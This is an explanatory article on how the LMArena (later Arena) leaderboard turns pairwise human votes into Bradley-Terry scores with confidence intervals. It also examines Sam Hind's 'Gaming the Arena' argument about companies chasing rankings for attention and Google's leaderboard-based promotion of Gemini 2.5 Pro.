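# Sam Hind's "Gaming the Arena" and the dispute over LMArena rankings

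## What is LMArena, and how does it turn votes into a ranking?

LMArena is a website where visitors ask two unnamed AI models a question, read both answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking of several hundred models. Sam Hind, a media scholar at the University of Manchester, argues in "Gaming the Arena" that such rankings have turned AI evaluation into a way of capturing attention, and that developers now build and present their models to top them. Whether he is right depends partly on what the ranking measures and how large a lead must be to be meaningful.

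### The trouble with fixed tests

The standard way to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is the static benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers used to score each model. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. GSM-8K contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains small programming tasks with test cases to check the code. Such benchmarks are popular largely because they cost little and anyone can repeat them.

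These tests also become less useful over time. Their questions circulate on the internet, where developers gather training text, so they eventually end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and a contaminated score partly measures memory. As models improve, their scores also approach the maximum, and the small differences that remain distinguish the best models poorly. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper in which the site's founders described it, listed these faults and another that new questions would not fix. People ask chatbots to draft letters or talk through a plan, and many such requests have no single correct answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which is otherwise severely critical of LMArena, agrees that multiple-choice tests had failed to reflect the open-ended ways people were using the models, and attributes the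 site's rapid rise to its filling that gap.

The founders had visitors supply new questions every day and used visitors' preferences instead of an answer key. The drawback of relying on preferences is that nothing in the basic procedure checks whether an answer is true.

### From a Berkeley project to a company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, with colleagues at Stanford and UC San Diego, opened the site as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The conversations spanned over 100 languages, though 77% were in English. In April 2025, when the site drew about a million visitors a month, its founders turned it into a company called LMArena, as McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*.

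On 28 January 2026 the site and the company shortened their name from LMArena to Arena. "LM" stood for "language model", and by then the rankings also covered images, video, web search and coding. Arena said in its announcement that it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Five months later, Arena (2026) reported twice as many monthly users and a total of 82 million votes.

The ranking that people usually quote, the main table for text conversations, uses only part of that total. When Arena (2026) updated it on 22 November 2026, it listed 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes. The other votes presumably came from other contests, from chats in which the visitor knew the models' names, or from votes that the company's filters removed.

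### One battle

Suppose a visitor asks LMArena to explain inflation to a ten-year-old. The site draws two models, sends both the prompt, and shows the replies side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can ask a follow-up question, though few do; conversations in the 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns. The visitor then chooses A, chooses B, calls it a tie, or marks both answers as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can reward a company for its reputation. The site calls this exchange a battle.

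LMArena's voters are unpaid, choose their own topics and have no marking scheme. Chiang and colleagues therefore chose paired comparison, because thousands of strangers are unlikely to agree on what deserves seven out of ten, but each can say which of two answers they prefer.

There is now good evidence that this was a sound choice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Voters were getting harder to please, yet among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat. A ranking built on comparisons therefore did not drift badly over that period,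 as one built on absolute marks would have.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, a large improvement. Yet over the same period, the overall share of "both are bad" votes rose only slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%. A model's rank therefore doesn't show how often users are satisfied with its answers.

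Arena does not count every vote. Software removes conversations in which visitors try to break the anonymity by asking a model its name, which make up less than 4% of votes according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). For the prompts that visitors submit most often, the company keeps a limited number of votes and discards the rest, about a tenth of all votes submitted. Since September 2025 it has also removed voters whose choices look statistically odd. Chiang and colleagues had outlined one way to find such voters, by comparing each of a person's votes with all earlier votes on the same two models and then testing whether the votes as a whole differ from the usual pattern by more than chance would explain.

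Votes now also come from direct chat, where visitors pick a model by name and talk to it. For years, these sessions did not affect the ranking. In March 2026 the company began turning 10% of them into battles between two randomly drawn models, and in May it started counting the results. These conversations are longer and harder than those in ordinary battles and involve more programming, so the mix of questions behind the scores has shifted.

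### From votes to scores

The number beside each model is its Arena score, and it works like a chess rating. Chess players know the scale from the Elo system, in which the gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's chance of winning. If A and B stand for the scores of two models, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A model with a 40-point lead should win about 56% of the battles that produce a winner. The exponent is −40/400, or −0.1, and 10 to the power −0.1 is 0.794. Adding 1 gives 1.794, and 1 divided by 1.794 is 0.557. The same steps give 64% for a 100-point lead.

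| Lead in points | Expected share of decided battles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

People who read the LMArena table like a sports league table will overestimate the gaps between models. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text table with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By the formula, it should win 51 of every 100 decided battles between them. The model in fifteenth place had 1,493 points and should still beat the leader 45 times in 100. Even IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, with 1,305 points, should beat the leader more than one time in five.

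The formula uses only the difference between two models' scores, so adding 1,000 points to every model would change no prediction, and a score of 1,527 means nothing on its own. The formula also links models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B at odds of two to one, and B beats C at two to one, the odds multiply, and A should beat C at four to one, or 80% of the time. This lets the table rank 427 models even though many pairs have rarely or never been compared. It relies on the procedure's boldest assumption, that one number per model can capture everything people like about its answers.

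LMArena took its rating scale from chess, and at first it used the Elo method too. An Elo rating changes after each game, so recent games count for more. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so there is no reason for its score to depend on the order in which the votes arrived. The site therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It uses the same curve as Elo (the founders' paper writes it with e in place of 10, which only changes the units), but it estimates all the scores together from all the battles. Chiang and colleagues say they switched to get better statistical estimates. Arena's *FAQ* adds that the model is easy to extend.

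To fit the scores, software starts with provisional values and calculates the probability of each recorded result under them. It then gives each battle a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability of the result that occurred. For a favourite with a 90% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.11 if it wins and 2.30 if it loses. The software adjusts the scores until the total penalty is as small as possible, which is the same as making the full set of recorded votes as probable as possible.

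With two models, the scores can match the results exactly. If A wins 560 of 1,000 battles against B, the fitted gap is 42 points, and the formula gives back the 56% win rate. With three models, an exact fit may be impossible. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their battles, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 60%, with the same number of battles for each pair. No three scores can reproduce these results, because if B scores above C, A's lead over C must be larger than its lead over B. The best fit puts A 47 points above B and B 47 above C, which predicts win rates of 57%, 57% and 63% instead of 60% for each pair.

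The scores also depend on which models played each other. If nearly all the battles in this example had been between A and B, the fit would have matched that pair's results closely, and the gap between A and B would have grown towards 70 points. To prevent this, the software weights each battle inversely to how often that pair has met. If one pair has met 10,000 times and another 1,000 times, each vote on the second pair counts ten times as much. The 2024 paper already included weights of this kind, and the company introduced an improved version in July 2025. The weighting makes the scores noisier, because a small number of votes can have a large effect.

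In battles that begin as direct chats, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model gained when the earlier part of the conversation came from the same developer. Arena added a term to the ranking formula for each effect and estimated its size from the votes, so that these advantages no longer count towards a model's score. Style control, which corrects for the length and formatting of answers, works the same way.

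In December 2025 LMArena released the code that does all this as a free software package called Arena-Rank. It covers the Bradley-Terry fit, the extra terms, the weights and the margins of error, and the company says it powers every ranking on the site. Such openness is unusual for a commercial ranking. However, LMArena publishes only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check the arithmetic and rerun it on the public portion, but they cannot rebuild the current table. The arithmetic also involves choices. Researchers at the University of Michigan, in *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), compared four ranking methods and found that the type of method and the way it is set up can change the results even on the same votes.

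### What happens to ties

The Bradley-Terry formula covers only wins and losses, but visitors can also vote "tie" or "both are bad". LMArena's code follows the usual solution, also used in chess, and counts either vote as half a win for each side. Two excellent answers therefore have the same effect on the scores as two useless ones.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model narrows the gaps between scores. If A wins 45 of 100 battles, B wins 30 and 25 are ties, A has won 60% of the decided battles, which corresponds to a 70-point lead. Counting the ties as half-wins lowers A's share to 57.5% and its lead to 53 points. Arena also publishes a ranking that leaves out ties. In November 2026, first and fifteenth place were 45 points apart in that version and 34 apart in the standard one. A given lead in the standard ranking therefore corresponds to a slightly higher share of decided battles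 than the formula suggests.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that ties make up a notable share of the votes and that Elo-type models do not account for them. Two of the paper's authors work in Berkeley's computer science department, and one of them, Ion Stoica, co-founded LMArena. The objection concerns the order of the scores less than their spacing, which matters to readers who want to know how much better one model is than another.

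### How much a lead means

Different visitors with different questions would have produced slightly different scores, so each score comes with a 95% confidence interval. In the version without ties, a Meta model in third place had 1,533 ± 8 points, an interval from 1,525 to 1,541. If the company repeated the vote many times with new voters drawn from the same public, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would give.

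The width depends mostly on the number of votes, and halving it takes four times as many. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point in the win rate corresponds to about seven points of score. A thousand votes give a win rate accurate to within about three percentage points either way, and so a score accurate to within about 22 points. With ten thousand votes, the margin falls to about 7. The published margins are consistent with this rough calculation: ±22 for a model with 1,098 votes, ±8 for the Meta model with 9,426, and ±4 for an Anthropic model with 64,350.

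This matters most when a model is new and people are paying attention to it. A public model can enter the ranking once its rating has settled and it has at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes, the interval around its rating would be about 44 points wide, while the top fifteen models in the standard table are all within 34 points of each other. According to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the Arena policy that sets the threshold, models typically have more votes by the time they appear in the ranking.

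For years the company dealt with the problem by letting models share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of clearly better models, those whose whole interval lay above its own. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* showed four models in first place, with scores from 1,451 down to 1,441. The rule accounted for uncertainty, but it also meant that a model could lose a share of first place by collecting more votes. GPT-4.5, the lowest-scoring of the four, had 14,644 votes. A version of GPT-4o with 40,052 votes scored one point lower and ranked second, because the extra votes had narrowed its interval enough to put it clearly behind the leader.

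In November 2025 Arena replaced this with two figures. The raw rank orders models by score, with no shared ranks. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. The Meta model had a raw rank of 3 and a rank spread of 1 to 7. Its best position assumes that its true score is 1,541, the top of its interval, and that every other model's score is at the bottom of its own interval. The two Google models above it had intervals starting at 1,537 and 1,540, so it would come first. Its worst position assumes that its true score is 1,525 and that every other model's score is at the top of its interval. Six models had intervals reaching above 1,525, so it would come seventh.

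The company counts two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap, which produces too many ties. The model in tenth place, from Google, had 1,514 ± 6 points and a spread of 4 to 20, which overlaps with the Meta model's 1 to 7. But its score interval ends at 1,520, five points below the start of the Meta model's, so there is good reason to think that the Meta model is stronger with these voters. Even overlapping score intervals don't reliably indicate a tie, because the margin on a difference is smaller than the two separate margins added together. For errors of 8 and 5 points, it is about 9.4 if the errors are independent. The Meta model led the fifth-placed model, at 1,523 ± 5, by 10 points, which is just enough to separate them even though their intervals overlap. It led the fourth-placed model, at 1,526 ± 8, by 7 points, which is too little to separate them because the margin on that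 difference is about 11.

Since the change, every table has exactly one model in first place, however small its lead. In the category for software and IT questions, Arena (2026) had Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,549 points and another model second with 1,548. A one-point lead predicts that the first model will win 501 of 1,000 matchups against the second, and the next week's votes could easily reverse it.

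The confidence intervals account only for random variation in who votes, such as the chance that this month's visitors happened to like one model a little more than next month's would. They don't account for visitors who differ from the people who will eventually use the model, or who prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one. Nine million votes can give a very precise estimate of what LMArena's visitors like, but adding more votes doesn't correct either problem.

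### Which models meet

LMArena's rule for choosing which two models a visitor sees has changed over time. The 2024 paper proposed choosing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about it. If two pairs were equally unpredictable, one with 100 votes would appear about a thousand times as often as one with 10,000. The aim was to reach a stable ranking with as few votes as possible.

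Visitors, however, come to try the newest and best models. In June 2025 LMArena said it showed new models more often to collect data on them faster, and top-voted models more often to give people good comparisons. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, normally gave public models a near-equal chance of appearing but allowed extra appearances for new and leading ones. The current version keeps that norm and still permits adjustments for the integrity of the ranking and the experience of users, but it no longer gives extra appearances for new and leading models as an example.

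Under both versions, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles involve only public models. So up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model running under a code name.

According to the policy, the weights also keep the scores unbiased however the company sets these chances. That is a fair claim about frequency, since a model's score should not rise or fall merely because the site showed it against some opponents more often than others. But the choice of pairs can still do harm, because a model that appears less often collects fewer votes, so its margin of error stays wide and its developer learns less about what visitors like.

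### Who watches the ranking

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes LMArena as the de facto standard for comparing language models, with influence on the press, the industry and academic research. The rankings appeal to journalists because a new leader makes a story that needs no technical explanation. They also help buyers. The November 2026 page lists a price and a typical cost per task beside each score, and recommends one model as a "daily driver" because it scores close to the leaders at a tenth of the price.

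Investors read the ranking as a measure of which company is ahead, and some have invested in the company that runs it. *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings*, published by the bank MUFG in July 2026, lists the top five models for July of each year since 2023. No entry appears in two successive years. The most recent list has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in first place, followed by three versions of Claude Opus and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The table gives names and ranks but no scores or intervals. By 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 models held the top three places and Claude Fable 5 had dropped to sixth, 23 points behind the leader. With that gap, it should still win about 47 of every 100 battles against the leader.

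## What does Hind's paper argue, and on what evidence?

In *Gaming the Arena*, Hind (2025) argues that a desire for attention is driving the spread of public contests between AI models, and that developers enter these contests hoping to be noticed. He treats LMArena as a piece of media culture and is less interested in the ranking's statistics than in why people care about it. He posted the paper as a preprint on 17 December 2025, six weeks before the site changed its name to Arena.

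According to his University of Manchester profile, Hind is a senior lecturer in digital media and culture in the department of Art History and Cultural Practices. He received his doctorate from the University of Warwick in 2017 for a thesis on maps, risk and navigation. He then worked at the University of Siegen in Germany before moving to Manchester in 2022. His first book, *Driving Decisions* (2024), is about how autonomous vehicles make sense of the world. His interests include technology competitions and how digital technologies move from the laboratory into ordinary use. LMArena involves both, as a contest that began as a university project and now has millions of visitors.

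Hind's method is technography, a close qualitative study of a technology through its interface, documents and how people use it. He draws on media studies, computer science, and science and technology studies, the field that examines how scientists and engineers work and how institutions and money shape what they produce.

### The argument in four steps

Hind's abstract is short, but it contains a chain of reasoning that starts with a technical problem and ends with a claim about business.

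1. Companies release new models almost daily, and researchers doubt that the older tests can keep up. The AI community therefore looks for new and independent ways to compare models.
2. Public contests meet this demand. Models fight what Hind calls gladiatorial-style "battles", and ordinary users decide who wins. He calls the spread of this format "arena-ization".
3. Success in a contest brings attention, both inside the AI community and outside it. Companies need that attention to expand and to sell their products, so the desire for it powers the spread of the contests.
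4. Developers therefore try to do well in the contests in order to capture attention, which Hind calls "arena gaming". At the extreme, they build models for the contest instead of for the people who will use them.

LMArena's founders would accept most of the first two steps. In the podcast *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), three of them talk to a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and start from the same complaint, that benchmarks lag behind the way people use AI. Their remedy is to have millions of users try the models and vote on them.

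The third step is about motives. Hind puts "viral" in quotation marks, a word from social media, where posts spread because people who see them pass them on. On LMArena, this might mean that a new model takes first place, its developer announces the result, readers visit the site to try the model, and their votes feed the next ranking. Journalists, buyers and investors do follow the table, so a high rank can bring valuable attention. But Hind also calls attention "critical" to the growth and sale of AI products, which is harder to accept as a claim about arenas, because ChatGPT became famous within weeks of its release in November 2022, months before LMArena existed. A high rank is probably worth more to a company that few people have heard of, or to one that wants to show it has caught up with a rival.

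The fourth step has a mild reading and a strong one, and much of the dispute depends on which one a critic has in mind. In the abstract, Hind says only that developers "hope to capture attention" through arena gaming, as a company does when it puts its rank in a press release. The strong reading comes from two summaries of the paper. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* describes arena gaming as optimizing models solely to dominate leaderboards, at the expense of real-world usefulness. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Arenas Enable Independent AI Model Evaluation, Benchmarking Innovation in Large Language Models* more cautiously describes a possible shift from building viable models to matching or beating the leaders.

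The strong reading is true only if the models themselves turned out worse for users than they would otherwise have been. A company could advertise its rank without changing how it trains its models. For instance, Google's promotion of Gemini 2.5 Pro by its place on LMArena would count as arena gaming in the mild sense, however Google trained the model. Hind's abstract and the two summaries don't mention that model.

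### Five reasons for LMArena's rise

Hind's abstract mentions five themes but does not name them. They are probably the five "key drivers" of LMArena's rise that OwnYourAI lists: critique of benchmarks, limits of expertise, scaling scoring, seeking user attention or participation, and model battling.

That list may be unreliable, because it comes from a consultancy's apparently automated summary. The summary's timeline is inconsistent, with the site reaching 800,000 votes on 1 March 2024 but only 500,000 four weeks later. Quantum Zeitgeist, whose text also seems to be machine-written, describes the general argument similarly but presents Hind as conducting his research independently, although he has a university post. The themes are still plausible, and LMArena's history includes an example of each.

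Besides the familiar worry that models have already seen the questions, the critique of benchmarks covers how they score models. According to OwnYourAI, Hind cites work by Campolo (2025) on how benchmarking reduces a model's complex abilities to one number on a prediction task. A single score can't show that a model explains a medical form well but writes poor poetry. LMArena only partly answers this critique, because its prompts are new every day but its main table still gives each model one number. The site also publishes narrower rankings, and Quantum Zeitgeist counts 19 categories for text alone, including mathematics, creative writing and several languages, but readers who look only at first place in the main table still get the single number that Campolo warns about.

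"Limits of expertise" presumably refers to who is qualified to judge a chatbot. A mathematician can mark a proof, but no profession has authority over the best way to word an apology to a neighbour. In the podcast, Midha and colleagues discuss why fresh, subjective data is crucial to making AI reliable. On LMArena, the person who asked for the apology decides which version is better, which seems right because that person knows the neighbour. But visitors also judge answers about drug interactions, where an expert would know things they don't.

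Scoring also had to become faster. Expert graders are slow and expensive, and a ranking that takes months to produce is out of date by the time it appears. When the founders announced the site on 3 May 2023, it had 4,700 votes. By 8 October 2025, the text contest had 4,222,042, and an image-editing contest had passed 17 million a week earlier. These totals appear in OwnYourAI's timeline, which also lists two attempts by the LMArena team to predict or replace the human judge. The first was a June 2023 paper on using language models as judges. The second was a May 2024 competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, with a first prize of $25,000 for predicting which of two answers people would prefer.

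The Kaggle contest is directly relevant to Hind's fourth step because a program that can predict votes can also score a model's draft answers during training, so a developer can adjust the model until the predicted votes improve. This gives developers a practical way to use a public contest to build a model for that contest. It doesn't show that any company has done so, and a developer could use the same program simply to find out what ordinary people find helpful. Midha and colleagues also discuss building a "CI/CD pipeline" for large models, a term from software engineering, where teams automatically test every change to a program before they release it. If developers routinely test models against public votes in the same way, the votes become part of how they build a model, whereas an outside examiner would see only the finished model.

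The fourth theme is participation, which depends on the site attracting attention. LMArena needs a constant supply of unpaid voters, and it recruits them by telling them that their votes matter. In an introduction to the company, it tells visitors that their battles "directly shape which AIs rise to the top". It adds that their preferences have changed how developers train models, which models they release and what they try to improve next. Visitors also get free access to the newest models, which the developers provide. The site needs these models to attract voters, while the developers need people to notice the ranking. Hind's abstract doesn't say whose desire for attention powers arena-ization, but on this evidence both the platform and the companies it ranks have that desire.

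Hind's fifth theme, model battling, is well supported as a point about language, but less so if he means that the format itself exists for show. LMArena's own staff describe the site as a tournament and speak of head-to-head battles. But the founders had a sound statistical reason to compare models in pairs, and the same votes would have produced the same scores if the site had called each battle a "comparison". It would probably have attracted fewer visitors under that name, and with fewer votes the scores would have been less precise.

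The battles are also blind. Voters can't see the models' names, so a famous company gets no direct help from its fame. LMArena is more fairly called a popularity contest in the sense that the model whose answers the most people like wins, and people can like an answer that is wrong. The phrase "popularity contest" is not in Hind's abstract or in either summary, so there is no good reason to attribute it to him.

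### Managers, players and referees

OwnYourAI reports that Hind compares the system to a game with four roles. Developers are the managers, their models are the players, voters are the referees, and LMArena is the administrator that runs the competition and calculates the rankings. The comparison is useful because it separates the developers, who gain from a high rank, from the models, which compete but have no stake in the result.

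A league is credible when it is independent, meaning that managers don't choose the referees and the administrator doesn't favour one club. On paper, LMArena has this independence, because developers supply the models, the public judges them and the platform calculates the scores. According to OwnYourAI, Hind sees threats to that independence in LMArena's move into business, in hidden funding arrangements and in private testing, where companies run unreleased models in battles without publishing their scores.

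The comparison is weakest where it treats voters as referees. A football referee applies written rules, and television replays can show that a decision was wrong. LMArena's voters have no rules to apply, and they set the task themselves by writing the prompt. They are more like talent show judges, except that each judge sees a separate performance. LMArena itself does much of a referee's job by removing suspicious votes and deciding which models are compared and how often.

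The four roles also leave out the spectators, the journalists, buyers and investors who never vote and only see the rankings. If developers are competing for attention, as Hind argues, these are the people who matter most to them. A company could in principle please voters but get no attention from spectators, for example by coming first in a narrow category that no one reports on. It could also impress spectators by announcing first place on a one-point lead, without improving its position among voters.

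### What the argument adds to older research

The idea that AI research is competitive predates Hind's paper. OwnYourAI connects the paper with recent arguments about the "competitive epistemologies" of AI research, meaning its habit of using competitions to find out what is true or best. The phrase almost certainly comes from "AI as a Sport: On the Competitive Epistemologies of Benchmarking", which Orr and Kang presented at a 2024 conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Their article has become a standard reference. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a statistical study of LMArena, cites it on the rising stakes of leaderboards, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper on power and injustice in AI evaluation, also lists it in its references.

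*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews similar complaints about ordinary benchmarks from several disciplines. It quotes a description of the field as "turning into a giant leaderboard", where researchers need good numbers to publish and get little credit for insight or explanation. The review also addresses Hind's opening point, that industry now has more influence over AI than universities do. Private companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Critics cited in the review argue that the usual tests suit those companies because the tests require a lot of data and computing power.

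Industry had almost completely taken over development of the largest models two years before LMArena opened, so the site can't have caused that takeover. At most, arenas gave companies that already dominated the field a new place to compete and a new audience. This fits Hind's account reasonably well, since he presents arena-ization as a result of commercial pressure. But the timing makes it harder to separate any effect the arenas had on models from the effect of the pressure that already existed.

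*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) traces public challenges in science back to the seventeenth century, when the mathematician Johann Bernoulli posed a problem to which only a few people knew the solution. In 1986 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, adopted for machine translation what became known as the common task framework, in which research groups work on the same task and organisers score the results in the same way. The authors report that others have called this objective scoring, combined with a culture of prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

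Their best example is CASP, a recurring competition to predict the shapes of proteins, which they credit with a pivotal role in the field and with helping to bring about a breakthrough on a fundamental problem. Teams receive the sequence of a protein whose structure laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and the organisers compare each prediction with the laboratory result. The teams surely wanted attention as well, but their desire to win did little harm because the reliable way to win was to predict the structures correctly.

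So competition and the desire for publicity can't be the whole problem, and a critic of LMArena has to explain what makes an arena different. According to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, a performance benchmark needs a task, a metric and a means of authenticating the result. CASP authenticates predictions by comparing them with protein structures determined in the laboratory. On LMArena, visitors invent the task and their votes supply the metric, but nothing outside the vote confirms that the winning answer was better. These voters are also potential customers, so a developer that studies what they like also learns about the market. That makes gaming the contest hard to tell apart from ordinary product development.

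*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that philosophers of machine learning have written mostly about opaque models and how to explain them, and have paid little attention to benchmarks. The paper sets out conditions under which a benchmark score can support a valid scientific conclusion. An Arena score is strong evidence of what LMArena's visitors prefer, but the claim that one model is more capable than another also depends on assuming that people prefer the answers of more capable models. Companies have an obvious reason to leave out that assumption when they announce a result, and Hind's account of attention helps explain the form their announcements take.

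### What a close study of one site can show

A technographer studying LMArena might cast some votes, note what appears on screen before and after each one, and read the site's announcements and policies in the order they appeared. The sources in OwnYourAI's timeline suggest that Hind relied heavily on such documents. These sources date from March 2023 to October 2025 and include blog posts by the founders, research papers, company news and vote totals from ranking pages.

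Documents like these are good evidence of how people present a technology and what they invite others to do with it. Vote data would not include the word "tournament" or the appeal to visitors to shape the future of AI. Documents can also establish the order of events. According to the timeline, the founders announced a company in April 2025, an investment in May, and a first commercial product, an evaluation service, in September. Those dates show that the platform's incentives changed, whether or not the change affected any scores.

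LMArena says the influence of votes on training benefits the public because it gives ordinary people a say in how companies build AI. Hind would call some of that influence "arena gaming". Both accept that developers respond to the ranking, but they disagree about whether the changes that win votes also make the models better for the people who use them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a statistical study of LMArena, complements Hind's paper. It covers about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers, which is enough data to show that the platform displayed some companies' models much more often than others' and retired models unevenly. It also measures how large these advantages were. Hind tries to explain what the study doesn't, which is why a company would go to so much trouble over a ranking on a website.

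### Why it cannot measure an effect on models

The strong reading of arena gaming is that models are different because LMArena exists. Testing that claim means comparing the models we have with the ones companies would have built without the ranking. A close reading of one site, however good, doesn't show what those other models would have been like.

Suppose a company's models start giving longer, friendlier answers in a year when LMArena's voters reward such answers. The company may have trained them to win votes, trained them on feedback from its own customers with similar tastes, or pursued some other goal that made answers longer as a side effect. The public documents could look identical in all three cases. A rise in the ranking wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because a model can gain the same number of points whether its answers became more accurate or only more charming.

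Chen and colleagues held the models constant, so that only the voters could have changed. To study arena gaming, a researcher would instead have to hold the judges constant and vary the training. The researcher could train two copies of a model, only one of them on arena votes, and then give both the same tests of accuracy and usefulness. If the copy trained on votes won more battles but did worse on the tests, that would be direct evidence for the strong reading. If it did better in both the battles and the tests, LMArena's more favorable description would be right.

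Motives are also hard to infer from documents. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) studies a program, built by the organisation LAION, that rates how attractive images are. It combines an audit of the program's ratings with a trace ethnography, which reconstructs people's work from the records it leaves behind. The audit found that the ratings reflected imperial, realist and male tastes, and the ethnography gave an account of how the program came about. But the researchers could not say why LAION's founder had chosen the datasets behind the program, and they warn that such a study is no substitute for interviews and long observation.

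To support his claim about a "viral" desire for attention, Hind needs evidence of what people at AI companies want, but he mentions no interviews with them in his abstract. Companies' public behaviour is some evidence, since they rarely advertise results they don't care about. But an advertisement shows only that the marketing department valued the rank. Internal messages or interviews with engineers would be far better evidence of whether the people who trained the model were aiming for it.

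The choice of LMArena also limits the argument. LMArena is a natural site to study because it is the most successful of its kind, but it can't show how far arena-ization has spread. Quantum Zeitgeist contrasts it with two other well-known rankings that don't depend on battles: Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used open benchmarks, and the leaderboard of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Fixed tests can also produce headlines. OpenAI's o3 model scored 25.3% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath when rivals were below 2%. The result later became controversial because OpenAI had quietly paid for the benchmark. OwnYourAI presents this case as part of Hind's argument, but FrontierMath doesn't use votes or battles. If anything, the case suggests that companies will seek attention through any kind of test people are watching.

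A study of a website also goes out of date quickly. OwnYourAI's timeline ends on 8 October 2025, the month before LMArena stopped letting models share a rank. LMArena can now announce a single winner for each contest, which fits Hind's account of the ranking as a source of attention better than the old rule did.

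## How did Google use the ranking to promote Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and mentioned LMArena in the second sentence. It released two updated versions by June, again citing a ranking based on visitors' votes each time. These announcements are good evidence of what Google wanted readers to notice, but much weaker evidence of how it trained the model, which is what the strong reading of "arena gaming" depends on.

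### Three rounds of announcements

Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote the launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). He mentioned the LMArena result before any other named result, writing that the model "debuts at #1 on LMArena by a significant margin". A few paragraphs later, he explained that LMArena measures human preferences and that the lead indicated a capable model with "high-quality style".

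Kavukcuoglu then turned to tests with answer keys. He wrote that the model led on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the mathematics competition AIME 2025. He reported that it scored 18.8%, the best result for a model working without tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by subject experts. It scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software.

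Google didn't say how large the "significant margin" was, but the trade press did. Buntz (2025) reported the figure in *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*, and Analytics Vidhya's *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump* (2025) gave the same lead over xAI's Grok-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A 40-point lead means winning about 56 of every 100 decided battles. That lead is statistically significant, since it exceeds the margin of error even for a new model, but it doesn't mean that most people would notice the difference, because voters would still prefer the rival's answer 44 times in 100.

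Gemini 2.5 Pro could debut in first place because people had already voted on it. Analytics Vidhya reported that it had been appearing in battles under the code name "nebula". This private testing gave Google a result it could publish on the same day as the model.

The second round began on 6 May, when Google released an update two weeks earlier than planned. This time it cited WebDev Arena, an LMArena contest in which people vote on web apps built by the models. In *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Google announced that the new version led that ranking and had beaten its predecessor by 147 points. It also reported a score of 84.8% on VideoMME, a test of video understanding. Google's announcement for programmers, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), had the WebDev Arena result under its first heading, near a chart and praise from customers. DeepMind's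 chief executive, Demis Hassabis, advertised first place in both WebDev Arena and LMArena's coding category in a post reproduced in Windows Central's *DeepMind CEO calls Google's updated Gemini 2.5 Pro AI "the best coding* (2025).

Later that month, at its I/O conference, Google published another post, titled *Gemini 2.5*. In the first bullet point, Google called 2.5 Pro the world-leading model across LMArena and WebDev Arena. Further down, it said that educators had preferred 2.5 Pro to other models for teaching. It also reported results for Deep Think, a mode that gives the model more time to reason, including 84.0% on MMMU, a test of reasoning about text and images.

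In June, Google announced another version that had gained 24 points on LMArena over the May version and kept first place with a score of 1,470. Google's announcement didn't include the model's lead over its rivals. It also reported a 35-point gain on WebDev Arena, first place on the programming test Aider Polyglot, and top-tier results on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Announcement | Points | Compared with | Expected share of decided battles |
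|---|---|---|---|
| March, LMArena text | about 40 (press figure) | Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 | 56% |
| May, WebDev Arena | 147 | Google's previous version | 70% |
| June, LMArena text | 24 | Google's previous version | 53% |
| June, WebDev Arena | 35 | Google's previous version | 55% |

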